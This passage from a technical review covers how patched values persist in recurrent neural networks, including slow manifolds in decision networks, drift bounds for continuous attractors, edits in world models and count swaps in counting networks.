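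Copying the whole state from the colour context into the motion context can fail even after the source has settled. A point on the colour line is not at rest in the motion context, so the state moves to the motion line, where it may settle at a point with a different output. The context never changed during a training trial, so training did not penalise the network for losing the total across such a change. One can check this without a patch by letting the network settle in one context, switching the context inputs and measuring how much the resting output changes.

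A whole-state swap also means something different here than in the sentiment classifiers, where the hidden state records a recent "not". Mante and colleagues' network receives the context as a separate input, so after the swap the target run keeps its own context and takes only the hidden state from the source.

### The line as a slow manifold

So far the line has stood for a set of resting positions. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, dispute this reading for a 100-unit network that performs the same task. They look for a spectral submanifold, an attracting curve or surface that is tangent to the slow eigenvectors at a fixed point and continues beyond the region where a linear approximation is valid. In this network one dimension is enough. The position $\eta$ on the curve follows a polynomial equation,

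$$\frac{d\eta}{dt} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} a_i\,\eta^i,$$

whose coefficients they fit to simulated runs of the full network.

Without sensory input, Marraffa and colleagues find a stable fixed point near the state in which trials begin. Nearby states quickly fall onto the curve and then move slowly along it towards this point. They interpret the earlier study's line of fixed points as this slow movement. With sensory input, the curve contains an unstable fixed point between two stable ones, which correspond to the two choices. The relevant input moves the unstable point and so determines which choice most starting states lead to. In the example with input on, the one-dimensional model reproduces the network's trajectories with an average error of about 0.03 on their normalised measure.

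They also report that the direction in which the input pushes the state along the curve does not determine the choice. One weak positive input, of strength 0.036, pushes the state towards the wrong choice, but the network still answers correctly. This may be a weaker objection to the selection vector than it seems, because their formulas suggest that they project the input onto the curve at right angles, and Mante and colleagues had already found that such a projection does not predict what the network integrates.

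### From a graded shift to an all-or-none effect

The two accounts make similar predictions immediately after a patch and different ones later. Near the unstable point $\eta_u$, the motion is approximately linear, with some growth rate $\kappa$:

$$\frac{d\eta}{dt} = \kappa\,(\eta - \eta_u) = b + \kappa\,\eta, \qquad b = -\kappa\,\eta_u.$$

When $\kappa\eta$ is small compared with $b$, this is an integrator that adds $b$ per unit of time. Positive evidence corresponds to an unstable point on the negative side. A patch that changes the position from $\eta$ to $\eta'$ produces the difference

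$$(\eta' - \eta)\,e^{\kappa t}.$$

For times much shorter than $1/\kappa$, the difference hardly changes, as in an integrator. Later it grows until the runs reach the stable points. If both runs started on the same side of $\eta_u$, they end at the same choice and the effect of the patch disappears. If they started on opposite sides, the difference becomes the full distance between the two choices, however small the patch was.

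The table shows this calculation for a simplified version in which the linear rule holds up to stable points at $-1$ and $+1$. The unstable point is at $-0.2$, and the unpatched run is at 0.1 when the patch occurs. Time is in units of $1/\kappa$.

| Position after the patch | Shift in an integrator | Shift at time 0.1 | Shift at time 1 | Final shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0 |
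| −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.44 | −1.09 | −2 |

An unbounded integrator patched to $-0.3$ would recover, because the evidence adds 0.2 per unit of time and the total would become positive after 1.5 units. The network in the table never recovers. A good test would therefore be to patch in a range of positions while the same evidence continues. The output, plotted against the patched position, should be close to a straight line at first and become a step at the unstable point by the end. Stronger positive evidence should move the step towards more negative positions. An experimenter who recorded only the final choice would see the step and could not tell whether the network had ever used a graded total.

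If the evidence stops after the patch, a state close to the central stable point drifts back towards it, and the patch's effect fades. Mante and colleagues also found stable points at both ends of the line, and on a curve there must be an unstable point between any two neighbouring stable ones. A patch that puts the state beyond one of these unstable points should therefore lead to a choice even without further evidence.

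How much this matters depends on whether a trial is long compared with $1/\kappa$, which varies with training. In Mante and colleagues' main network, stronger evidence still led to positions further along the line at the end of the stimulus, so the states had not all converged. Mante and colleagues also trained a variant only on strong evidence, without internal noise. It developed a saddle point instead of a line attractor, and its states quickly moved to one of two endpoints whatever the strength of the evidence. A network doesn't need to integrate for long when every sample is reliable. In another variant, trained to decide within a limited time, the slow points lay along a curve but the state drifted strongly towards one choice. The selection vector worked in the same way in all three networks, so finding a selection vector does not show that the network can hold a patched value.

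Marraffa and colleagues' sharp boundary comes from an analysis with constant input and no noise. They later add noise as a small disturbance. When the evidence fluctuates from moment to moment, the unstable point moves with it, and a state near the boundary can still end up on either side. Averaged over trials, the final output should therefore change gradually across the boundary.

### High-variance and functionally relevant connections

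A small difference early in a trial also decided the outcome in an experiment on the networks' weights. Krause, Cook and colleagues, in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks* (2022), trained 20 networks with 100 units each on the context-dependent task. Fewer than ten dimensions explained over 95% of the variance in the activity, but the recurrent weight matrix $W$ was not similarly low-dimensional. They decomposed $W$ into singular vectors, kept the $k$ components with the highest variance and ran the network with the reduced matrix. One example network needed 88 components to keep its error within four times the original.

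Adding components did not steadily improve performance. With 60 components, this network performed well in the two conditions examined more closely. With 61, the runs that should have ended at choice 1 ended at choice 2. The 61st component substantially changed the recurrent dynamics only in the region that the state crosses at the start of a trial, and the later dynamics did not correct the error. This would be expected if early states lie close to a boundary between the two choices.

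Krause and colleagues therefore looked for "operative dimensions", directions in the weight matrix whose removal most changes the network's next step. For a unit vector $a$, they compute

$$\widehat{W} = W - a\,(a^\top W), \qquad \Delta f = \lVert x_{t+1} - \hat{x}_{t+1}\rVert,$$

where $\hat{x}_{t+1}$ is the next state with the reduced matrix. They choose the $a$ that makes $\Delta f$ largest, then repeat the search among directions at right angles to those already found. They do this at more than 100 states along the network's average trajectories and combine the results, giving more weight to directions with larger effects. On average over the 20 networks, 15 of these dimensions in the column space of $W$ were enough to restore performance, or 27 in the row space. The reduced networks also followed nearly the same trajectories as the originals. Dimensions from randomly chosen states, which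 the network does not normally visit, worked much worse.

The column and row spaces of $W$ are directly relevant to a position patch. For a slow mode with an eigenvalue near zero, the linearised equation gives $r \approx W G\,r$ and $\ell^\top \approx \ell^\top W G$. The line's direction $r$ must therefore lie approximately in the column space of $W$, and the selection vector $\ell$, after division by the units' slopes, must lie approximately in the row space. Removing column dimensions can damage the direction in which the recurrent connections move the state, and removing row dimensions can damage how they read it.

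The counts of 15 and 27 are dimensions of the connections needed across both contexts and the whole trial, including the parts that return the state to the line, so they are not the number of variables in the network. Some dimensions matter mainly late in a trial, so adding only the first few often made performance worse. Still, the experiment shows that variance is a poor guide to where to patch, because a high-variance component of the weights can be unnecessary for the task and a lower-variance one can determine the network's answer.

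### Perturbing a latent circuit

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, tested the direction of an intervention more directly. They trained 200 networks, each with 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory units in the main version, and fitted a circuit of eight nodes to each network's activity. Two nodes represent the contexts, four the sensory evidence (left, right, red and green) and two the choices. The circuit state $x$ produces the activity $y$ of the full network through

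$$y = Qx,$$

where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular and have length 1. In their main example, the fit explained 96% of the variance in activity that they had not used for fitting.

In the fitted circuits, the motion context node inhibits the colour nodes, and the colour context node inhibits the motion nodes. This mechanism was tested in the full network by translating a change in the connection from node $j$ to node $i$ into a change of the recurrent weights proportional to $q_i q_j^\top$, where $q_i$ is the $i$th column of $Q$. As the fitted circuit predicted, weakening the inhibition of the colour nodes in the motion context made the network's choices sensitive to colour, and weakening the connection from the red node to the right choice node made right choices less frequent in the colour context.

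They also stimulated the network's units along two directions that carry information about motion. One came from the latent circuit and the other from a linear decoder trained to predict motion strength from the activity. Stimulation along the circuit's motion axis shifted choices in the expected direction. Stimulation of the same size along the decoder axis had little effect, although that axis represented motion equally well in both contexts. Irrelevant evidence that appears in a decoded signal may therefore have little influence on the choice.

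Langdon and Engel also found Mante and colleagues' selection vector in their own networks, and regard it as a local linear description of the inhibitory circuit. Inhibition may therefore be compatible with Mante and colleagues' account, in which the irrelevant input enters at full strength and the dynamics then cancel it, even though the two seem to conflict. It is harder to establish which mechanism the monkeys use. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted the recordings equally well using models whose recurrent dynamics change with context and models whose inputs change slightly with context.

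Langdon and Engel's perturbations change connections from the context and sensory nodes, or add activity along a sensory axis, but none replaces the decision variable. The natural next step would be to copy the difference between the two choice nodes from one run into another. Doing this with the columns of $Q$ would leave evidence still on its way from the sensory nodes in the target run, as in the two-unit example. Linearising the eight-node circuit would give a selection vector that includes this evidence. Copying all eight nodes would also transfer the context, because the cue in these networks is brief and the hidden state has to retain it. A colour run's state would then turn a motion run into a colour run, and evidence after the swap would have to be counted by colour.

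## How long a patched value lasts in memory networks

The line in the decision network may be a slow manifold rather than a line of fixed points. If so, a value patched into it will drift. Memory tasks are the best place to study this drift because no evidence arrives during the delay, so the stored value should not change. In *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) explain why some drift is practically unavoidable and how far a stored value can drift in a given time.

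### What a small change of the weights does to a line

Their simplest example is a network of two units that inhibit each other:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1 + [1 - x_2]_+, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -x_2 + [1 - x_1]_+,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers by zero. Whenever the two activities are non-negative and sum to 1, neither changes. The fixed points therefore form a segment from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. In continuous time, an eigenvalue of 0 plays the role that 1 plays in a network that runs in steps. Here the eigenvalue is 0 along the segment and $-2$ across it, so a displaced state quickly returns to the line. The difference $s = x_1 - x_2$ can serve as the line coordinate.

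Suppose the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ changes by a small random amount $\varepsilon_{ij}$. The end of the line where only unit 1 is active remains a stable resting point, slightly displaced, if unit 1's weight onto itself rises by more than its weight onto unit 2 ($\varepsilon_{11} > \varepsilon_{21}$). The other end remains stable if $\varepsilon_{22} > \varepsilon_{12}$. If the changes are independent and identically distributed, each condition holds half the time.

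| Ends that stay stable | What is left of the line | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | One stable point between the ends | 1/4 |
| One | One stable point, at that end | 1/2 |
| Both | Two stable ends and an unstable point between them | 1/4 |

This agrees with Ságodi and colleagues, who find a single fixed point with probability 3/4 and three with probability 1/4. The line persists only if $\varepsilon_{11} = \varepsilon_{21}$ and $\varepsilon_{22} = \varepsilon_{12}$, which has probability zero, so the system is structurally unstable.

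The size of the change makes no difference to this classification, but it does determine how fast the state moves. Suppose each unit's weight onto itself falls by $2\delta$ and its weight onto the other unit rises by $\delta$. Then

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -3\delta s,$$

so a patch that shifts $s$ loses its effect at the rate $3\delta$. If the weights onto themselves rise by $\delta$ and the others fall by $2\delta$, the sign is reversed and the shift grows. With $\delta = 0.001$, 74% of the shift is left after 100 time units in the first network, while in the second it has grown to 135%. After 1,000 time units, the first network retains 5% of the shift, and the second has usually moved to one of its ends. The two networks have different fixed points from the moment $\delta$ exceeds zero, yet over 10 time units both are within about 3% of an exact integrator.

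### The persistent manifold theorem

Fenichel's persistent manifold theorem, from 1971, explains why the change is so gentle at first. It applies to smooth systems with a bounded, connected curve or surface of fixed points that is normally hyperbolic, which for an attractor means that every direction off it has an eigenvalue with a clearly negative real part. If the equations of such a system change by a small enough amount, a curve or surface of the same shape survives close to the original. States that start on it stay on it unless they leave at an edge, and nearby states still fall onto it. States move along it slowly, at a speed proportional to the size of the change in the equations.

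Normal hyperbolicity still requires that states everywhere approach the remaining slow manifold faster than they move along it. In the two-unit example, the rates are about 2 toward the line and $3\delta$ along it.

The theorem covers finite lines and rings but not an infinite line, which would need a more general version. Strictly, it also excludes networks with the kinked response $[\cdot]_+$. For these, Ságodi and colleagues rely on separate results that apply only when the manifold attracts all states, as it does in the two-unit network.

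Ring attractors behave in the same way. Ságodi and colleagues randomly changed the weights of a six-unit version of other researchers' model of the fruit fly's sense of direction. Before the changes, the network had a ring of fixed points, one for each heading. Afterwards, between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points remained on a slow ring. Their number depended on the direction of the change in weight space and stayed the same over a range of change sizes.

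They also prove a converse. If the fastest movement along a slow manifold has speed $\eta$, changing the network's rates of change by at most $\eta$ turns the manifold into an exact continuous attractor. The maximum drift speed therefore measures how far a network is from having an exact continuous attractor. However, the proof adjusts the rates freely at every state, and there may be no setting of the network's weights that produces that change.

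### When a memory network must be near a continuous attractor

A network could in principle remember a number in some other way, for example by passing activity down a chain of units. Ságodi and colleagues give four conditions that rule this out:

1. Hidden states and stored values correspond approximately one to one, and smoothly.
2. The stored value drifts at a bounded speed.
3. The memory withstands brief disturbances of the hidden state.
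4. The memory withstands small lasting changes of the network's dynamics, such as changes of its weights.

The first condition requires the states to form a curve or surface with the same shape as the variable, such as a line for a bounded quantity or a ring for an angle. A chain of units fails this condition. The second requires the stored value to change slowly. The third and fourth together make the manifold attract nearby states and remain normally hyperbolic.

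The third condition is especially important for patching. Some of the networks Ságodi and colleagues examined have ten units, with weights set by a method that places fixed points on a ring. States pushed within the plane of the ring returned to the ring, but states pushed out of the plane by only 0.00001 typically moved away from it. A position patch in such a network would have to land almost exactly on the ring, and a plot of the ring and its fixed points would not show this problem.

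### Slow rings in trained networks

Ságodi and colleagues used two main tasks to see which solutions training produces. In the memory-guided saccade task, the network sees a target on a circle and has to report its position after a delay of 50 to 400 steps. In the other task, the network receives a turning speed at each of 256 steps and has to output the current angle, so it must integrate the speed around a circle. They trained LSTMs, GRUs and ungated networks with three activation functions, using ten networks for each type and size and adding noise to the hidden state. The networks had 64, 128 or 256 units, or half as many for the LSTMs.

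They then ran the networks without noise for 16 times the length of a trial, fitted a closed curve through the slow parts of the trajectories, and marked the points where movement along the curve changed direction. The networks that had learned the task had a slow manifold shaped like the variable, most often a ring on which stable points alternated with saddle points. The linearised dynamics had one eigenvalue near zero and a clear gap before the next, as normal hyperbolicity requires. The number of fixed points varied widely, and LSTMs and GRUs showed the same pattern. The curve fitting did not work for every network, and the paper describes the manifold's shape explicitly only for a representative set.

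A less common solution has no resting states. The ring repels nearby states, which settle into small cycles on a doughnut-shaped surface around it. Each cycle stands for roughly one angle, and movement around the cycle has little effect on the readout. A position patch should therefore change the angle and leave the phase of the cycle unchanged. As with the oscillating sentiment network, one can't find the position by waiting for the state to come to rest.

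Over the 256 steps of the integration task, the average memory error stayed below the limit set by the maximum drift speed. When the networks ran indefinitely, the error was instead roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points. Two networks could therefore be equally accurate at the end of a trial but have very different errors later.

None of these experiments swaps an angle between runs. In the integration task, however, a learned linear map sets the hidden state to a given starting angle, and the network then adds turning speeds to that angle. This resembles a patch, but it replaces the whole hidden state and happens only at the start, where the network was trained to handle it.

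### A time limit for the integrator

The maximum drift speed gives a simple guarantee for a patched value. Let $s$ be the position on the slow manifold after the off-line component has faded, and suppose that no input arrives. The position then follows some equation

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = g(s), \qquad |g(s)| \le v,$$

where $v$ is the maximum drift speed. If the patch sets the position to $s'$ at time 0, integrating both sides gives

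$$|s(t) - s'| = \left|\int_0^t g(s(u))\,du\right| \le v\,t.$$

An integrator would keep the value at $s'$, so its prediction is off by at most $vt$. The error therefore stays within a tolerance $a$ until at least $t = a/v$. With a drift speed of 0.001 per unit time and a tolerance of 0.1, this is 100 time units. Ságodi and colleagues state the bound for the average error over all positions, but the argument holds for each position separately.

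The patch may also be slightly wrong. If the state reaches the manifold at a distance $e_0$ from the intended position, the bound becomes $e_0 + vt$. An initial error of 0.05 halves the safe period in the example to 50 time units. In the linear two-unit example from the background, ignoring the left eigenvector made $e_0$ equal to 1.

The error bound set by the drift speed still holds after later inputs if each input moves the state by the same amount at every position along the line. Otherwise, each input adds to a second error, which the drift speed does not limit.

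Experimenters often compare a patched run with an unpatched one. The two can drift in opposite directions, so the error in the difference can reach $2vt$, and the guaranteed period is again only 50 time units. For a small shift, this bound usually overstates the error, because two nearby states drift at almost the same velocity. The time constant of the slow mode then gives a better estimate, as it did for the sentiment LSTM.

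All these periods are worst-case guarantees. A state near a fixed point moves more slowly than $v$, and on a ring with isolated stable points it eventually stops.

### Passing a short test with four stable points

A network that can hold only four angles indefinitely may look like an integrator in a short experiment. Suppose the position $\theta$ on a ring follows

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -0.001\,\sin 4\theta.$$

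The stable points are at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, with unstable points halfway between them. The maximum drift speed is 0.001 radians per unit time. Solving the equation for three patched angles gives the following positions, in radians.

| Patched angle | After 20 time units | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.53 |

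After 20 time units, each angle is within 0.02 of the patched value. A plot of observed against predicted angles would have a slope close to 1 and would not reveal that the network has only four permanent memories. After 100 time units, the largest error is just under 0.1, as the bound requires. Each angle eventually settles at the nearest stable point, so after 1,000 time units the first two patches have nearly the same result, and the third, which started beyond the unstable point at 0.79, is a quarter of a turn away.

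Testing for longer than a training trial would expose this, particularly with patched values on both sides of an unstable point. Values patched at the stable points would pass at any delay. The number of stable points also matters. With 32 evenly spaced stable points and unstable points halfway between them, no angle would drift by more than 0.098 radians. At a tolerance of 0.1 radians, such a network would work as well as an exact ring attractor as long as no noise or input disturbed it.

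### Lower drift with divisive normalisation

Some designs drift less than others. Gu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, built a network around divisive normalisation, an operation found in many parts of the cortex in which the pooled activity of a population divides the input to each neuron. Their network has excitatory units $R$ and inhibitory units $G$. Without noise, they follow

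$$\tau_R \frac{dR}{dt} = -R + \frac{J f(R) + I}{\eta + G}, \qquad \tau_G \frac{dG}{dt} = -G + W f(R),$$

where $I$ is the input, $J$ and $W$ are positive weights, $f$ is the response curve and $\eta$ is a positive constant that prevents division by zero. When the excitatory units become more active, $G$ rises and reduces their drive, which keeps positive feedback under control.

In the memory-guided saccade task, this network's slow manifold consisted mostly of points with almost no movement in either direction. The maximum drift speed was about 0.001 to 0.0001. If these figures are in radians per unit time, a patched angle would stay within 0.1 radians of its initial value for roughly 100 to 1,000 time units. Gu and colleagues did not patch the network.

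The low drift does not seem to depend on dividing by the inhibition. When Gu and colleagues subtracted the inhibition instead, the network still learned the saccade task and had much the same fixed points. The GRUs and LSTMs in their study failed to learn this task, so their drift can't be compared.

When the network had to integrate turning speeds, subtractive inhibition broke the ring into many stable points, although accuracy on the task remained competitive. With divisive inhibition, saddle points outnumbered stable ones. Stable and unstable points have to alternate on a ring with isolated fixed points, so their numbers should be equal, and the excess of saddle points probably reflects how the analysis classified points with almost no drift. A patched angle should still be more likely to get stuck at a stable point between inputs in the subtractive network.

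A disadvantage of a flat manifold is that nothing on it corrects the effects of noise. If noise adds an independent error of about 0.01 radians per time unit, the typical error after 100 units is 0.1 radians, even with no drift. Gu and colleagues found that in longer runs the stored angle wandered this way in the divisive network, while the stable points of the subtractive network limited the error. One should therefore average over many noisy runs before attributing the spread of patched values to the patch, though the average can look right even when individual runs have lost the value.

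### Edits in recurrent world models

None of the studies of memory networks above edited the state in the middle of a run. Two studies of world models, which are networks trained to predict how an environment will change, did so with a more complicated state. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, trained a recurrent network with a 192-dimensional hidden state on simulations of two discs that move and collide in a square arena. A disc's velocity stays constant until it hits something, so once observations stop, the network has to remember each velocity and add it up over time to predict positions.

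Liu and Chen wanted to change one velocity component of one disc with a single edit, then let the network predict the next 12 steps without observations. They ran 1,024 pairs of simulations that were identical until one velocity component changed, and computed the difference between each pair's hidden states at that moment. A singular value decomposition gave the $r$ directions that best account for these differences. A linear map with a constant term then predicted how far to move the hidden state along each direction, given the discs' positions and velocities and the requested change. This edit copies nothing from a source run, unlike a position patch.

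The edit failed with one or two directions. Four was the smallest number tested that worked in at least two of three networks. The same procedure, with no further changes, then passed in two of three newly trained networks. In the third, only 71% of the cases without a collision met all the criteria. Neither random edits of the same length nor edits meant for the other disc redirected the prediction as requested. The procedure also worked for simultaneous changes to both velocity components of a disc, although it had been fitted only to single changes.

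The edits of position were inconclusive because the predictions met the main criterion after the intended edit, after a random edit, and after no edit. The requested shifts, of 0.05 to 0.20 in an arena about 10 wide, may have been too small for this criterion to detect.

Unlike a shift along an ideal line attractor, the edit in the world model changes direction over time. In their follow-up, *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) tracked the difference between edited and unedited hidden states. After one step, only 0.8% to 13.7% of the difference's squared length was still in the original four directions, yet the edit continued to influence the predictions. An experimenter who measured the edited value only along those directions would wrongly conclude that it had vanished.

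To follow the edit, one has to update the directions at every step. If $J_0, J_1, \dots$ are the Jacobians along the unedited run, a small shift $\Delta h_0$ becomes

$$\Delta h_k \approx J_{k-1}\cdots J_1 J_0\,\Delta h_0$$

after $k$ steps. Chen and Liu applied the same product to the four original directions. The resulting four-dimensional space contained 87% to 97% of the difference after one step and 88% to 98% after twelve. These high figures are partly built in. The edit starts in the original four directions, so in any smooth network a small enough edit stays in their image. What the figures show is that the edits were small enough for the linear approximation to get the direction mostly right.

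In a stronger test, Chen and Liu replaced the actual difference at a later step with the one calculated from the Jacobians, then restarted the full network from there. Across nine networks, the restarted predictions kept between 74% and 103% of the original edit's improvement. An LSTM gave similar results with six directions, but its initial edit used the hidden state from a run with the changed velocity, which makes the test easier.

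The directions also depend on the starting state. The edit itself changed which directions most influenced the next eight steps. A single linear map computed at the unedited state predicted the effect of a full-size edit on those steps with an error of 19% to 116% of the effect's size, depending on the network and whether collisions were involved.

Even so, the edit fitted at step 7 also worked at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9, without refitting, in two of the three new networks. This may be because the network had just received an observation in each case, so the edit imitated how a new velocity enters the hidden state. The next step would then move this information into other directions, as happens to a word's initial displacement in a sentiment classifier. If this explanation is right, directions fitted several steps after the last observation should differ from those fitted immediately after it,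 and might change less from one step to the next.

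## Swapping the count between runs of a counting network

Networks that count provide the most direct example of swapping a running total between runs. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland trained recurrent networks to count tokens, then copied the count from one run into another. They checked whether the second run stopped where a simple counting program would.

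### The task and two programs for it

Each sequence begins with 1 to 20 demonstration tokens, followed by a trigger token. The network must then produce the same number of response tokens and finish with an end token. Psychologists have given a version of this task to people whose language lacks exact number words. The networks learn only to predict the next token, with no labels for the number.

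Grant and colleagues left the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training and used them to check generalisation. They trained five networks of each type on each variant of the task, mostly with 128 units, and analysed them once they answered more than 99% of trials correctly. The task has three variants:

- Multi-Object has three kinds of demonstration token and a separate response token.
- Single-Object has one kind of demonstration token and a separate response token.
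- Same-Object uses one token for both purposes.

The Up-Down program solves all three with two variables. Count goes up by one with each demonstration token and down by one with each response, and Phase records whether the trigger has appeared. The program stops when Count reaches zero in the response phase. In the Multi-Object and Single-Object variants, Count is an ordinary integrator, in which a demonstration token is worth $+1$ and a response token $-1$. Phase matters only for the output. In the Same-Object variant, the value of the token depends on Phase:

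$$N_t = N_{t-1} + (1 - 2P_t),$$

where $N$ is Count and $P$ is 0 before the trigger and 1 after it. The trigger thus reverses the value of every later token, much as "not" does in the toy sentiment language, except that the effect never wears off.

The Up-Up program also has a Phase variable but keeps two totals. Demo Count is the number of demonstration tokens, Resp Count is the number of responses, and the program stops when they are equal. The two programs always give the same answers, so the network's ordinary behaviour can't distinguish them.

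### What one swap should do

Suppose the target run has processed five demonstration tokens and the trigger and has produced two responses, so it has three left. The source run has processed twelve demonstration tokens and produced five responses, so it has seven left. The two programs make different predictions for this pair of runs.

| Variable copied from source to target | Responses still to come |
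|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Count | 7 |
| Demo Count | 12 − 2 = 10 |
| Resp Count | 5 − 5 = 0 |

After a successful Count swap, the target produces seven more responses and stops, for a total of nine responses to five demonstration tokens. This total is wrong for the task, but it matches what the program would produce after the same swap.

Some sources are more informative than others. If the source had received nine demonstration tokens and produced two responses, copying Count and copying Demo Count would both lead to seven more responses. Copying the entire hidden state would give seven with either source. A source that has received seven demonstration tokens and no trigger distinguishes copying Count from copying the entire state. Copying only its Count still leads to seven responses, whereas copying everything would return the target to the demonstration phase. Grant and colleagues pick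 a random moment in each run, from either phase, so their data include such pairs.

Swapping Phase also has definite consequences. If the target has seen one demonstration token and the source is already responding, copying the source's Phase into the target should make the target produce one response and stop, even though it never received its own trigger.

The Count swap tests whether the network keeps the new value, lowers it by one with each response, and produces the end token when the value reaches zero, as the integrator model predicts.

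### Training and scoring the swaps

Grant and colleagues fitted a separate DAS map for each variable, using 10,000 swaps for training and 1,000 for testing. Each swap changed the state at a single time step and replaced 16 or 64 of the transformed coordinates, whichever worked better. For the LSTMs, the state included the memory cell, which an LSTM carries forward alongside its hidden activity. If the target run was still in the demonstration phase, it received a random number of more demonstration tokens and then the trigger, so the network had to add to the new value before counting down.

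A swap succeeds only if the network predicts every remaining response and the end token correctly, so one extra response is scored the same as ten. A graded score could have measured how far the number of responses was from the correct number.

Even a swap with no effect would succeed whenever the two runs happened to have the same value. Under the study's sampling, this would happen in about 8% of Count swaps. It would happen in 50% of Phase swaps, because half of the sampled moments fall in each phase.

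### Results for the three variants

The table gives the IIA for the main comparisons. An orthogonal map is the rotation used in standard DAS, and a linear map may also stretch and skew the space.

| Network and map | Variable | Multi-Object | Single-Object | Same-Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, orthogonal | Count | 0.946 | 0.908 | 0.370 |
| GRU, orthogonal | Phase | 0.937 | 0.889 | 0.373 |
| GRU, orthogonal | Demo Count | 0.481 | 0.606 | 0.250 |
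| LSTM, orthogonal | Count | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.958 |
| LSTM, orthogonal | Phase | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.950 |
| LSTM, orthogonal | Demo Count | 0.542 | 0.409 | 0.860 |
| GRU, linear | Count | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.991 |
| GRU, linear | Demo Count | 0.917 | 0.984 | 0.974 |
| LSTM, linear | Count | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| LSTM, linear | Demo Count | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.985 |

In the Multi-Object networks, orthogonal swaps of Count and Phase almost always have the effect the Up-Down program predicts, but swaps of Demo Count succeed only about half the time. Even that rate overstates the evidence for the Up-Up program, because Demo Count and Count are equal until the trigger appears. In at least a quarter of the pairs, both runs are in the demonstration phase, where a network that tracks only Count would pass the Demo Count test.

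These swaps are strong evidence that a recurrent network can use a running total as a causal variable. After a swap, the network continues as if it had reached the new count itself, even though the count was never a training target. In the GRUs, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of Count rose at about the same point in training as task accuracy, and wider networks usually reached a higher IIA.

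In the Same-Object GRUs, orthogonal swaps of Count succeed only 37% of the time, and swaps of Phase do worse than a swap with no effect would. The Same-Object LSTMs, by contrast, reach 0.958 for Count. Their result of 0.860 for Demo Count also makes it harder to say which program they follow.

A plot of the first two principal components of one Same-Object GRU's state suggests an explanation. The state moves along a line during the demonstration phase. At the trigger, it jumps to the start of a parallel line and moves along it in the same direction. Its speed and stopping point depend on the number of demonstration tokens.

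Grant and colleagues wrote a third program, Increment-Up, to resemble this behaviour. It has a Progress variable that increases by one with each demonstration token and returns to zero at the trigger. After $n$ demonstration tokens, each response increases Progress by $20/n$, and the program stops when Progress reaches 20. With five demonstration tokens, for example, Progress goes to 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 during the response phase.

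In such a network, the number of responses left depends on both the position on the line and the step size. A Progress of 12 leaves two responses after five demonstration tokens but four after ten. Patching the position should therefore transfer the proportion of the work already done, and the target's own step size would determine how many responses remain. Yet orthogonal swaps of Progress reached an IIA of only 58.1% in the network that inspired the Increment-Up program. One likely reason is that Increment-Up always stops at 20, whereas the network's stopping point varies.

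### Orthogonal and linear maps

With linear maps, the Same-Object GRUs reach an IIA of 0.991 for Count and 0.992 for Phase. A two-unit example shows how an orthogonal map can fail on a network that a linear map fits perfectly.

Suppose the hidden state is

$$h = c\,(1, 0) + q\,(0.6, 0.8),$$

where $c$ is the count and $q$ is 0 before the trigger and 5 after it. The two directions are not perpendicular. An orthogonal map has to use the same direction for reading the count and for changing it, and each obvious choice causes a different problem.

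| Reading direction | Writing direction | Result of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Count is wrong by 3 whenever the two runs are in different phases |
| (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | Count is right, but raising it by 4 lowers $q$ by 2.4 |
| (1, −0.75) | (1, 0) | Both variables are right |

The second swap moves the state about halfway back to the demonstration phase. Only the third swap, which requires a linear map, reads along one direction and writes along another, as a position patch does with the left and right eigenvectors. A low score for an orthogonal map may therefore mean only that the network stores its variables in directions that aren't perpendicular. Grant and colleagues suspect that wider networks score better because two subspaces are more likely to be nearly perpendicular in higher dimensions.

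They nevertheless do not conclude that the Same-Object GRUs have distinct Count and Phase variables like those of the Multi-Object networks. Their caution is justified, because linear maps also fit the Up-Up program in these networks, with swaps reaching 0.974 for Demo Count and 0.981 for Resp Count. Count is Demo Count minus Resp Count, so a state that contains any two of these numbers also contains the third. The experimenter therefore has some choice of axes, as with sentiment and intensity in star ratings.

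The Demo Count result, an IIA of 0.985 in the Multi-Object LSTMs, still shows that these networks usually retain two separate totals, although the Up-Down program needs only their difference. In the example with twelve and five tokens, a Demo Count swap should lead to ten more responses. For that to happen, the part copied from the source must carry the 12, and the part that stays in the target must carry the 2. A network that remembered only Count and Phase would have lost both numbers.

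Linear maps fit some cases better than others. For the Progress variable of the Increment-Up program, they reach 89.4% in the Same-Object GRU and 72.2% in a Multi-Object GRU. But 89.4% is high for a program that the network may not be using, so even a good linear fit is modest evidence for a particular program, and non-linear maps would be even more permissive.

### Two neurons and one learned direction

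In an LSTM with 20 units, the plotted activity of two neurons closely follows the count over a trial. Grant and colleagues copied both neurons' activity from one run into another and reached an IIA of 0.399. The failures showed no consistent pattern, such as always stopping one response early.

In the same network, a one-dimensional linear map reached 0.826 for Count, so swapping one learned direction transferred the count about twice as often as swapping the two neurons together, which reached 0.399. That is still well above the 0.08 expected from a swap that does nothing, so the two neurons have some effect. But most of the 20 neurons appear to contribute to the count, so changing only two leaves many traces of the old value.

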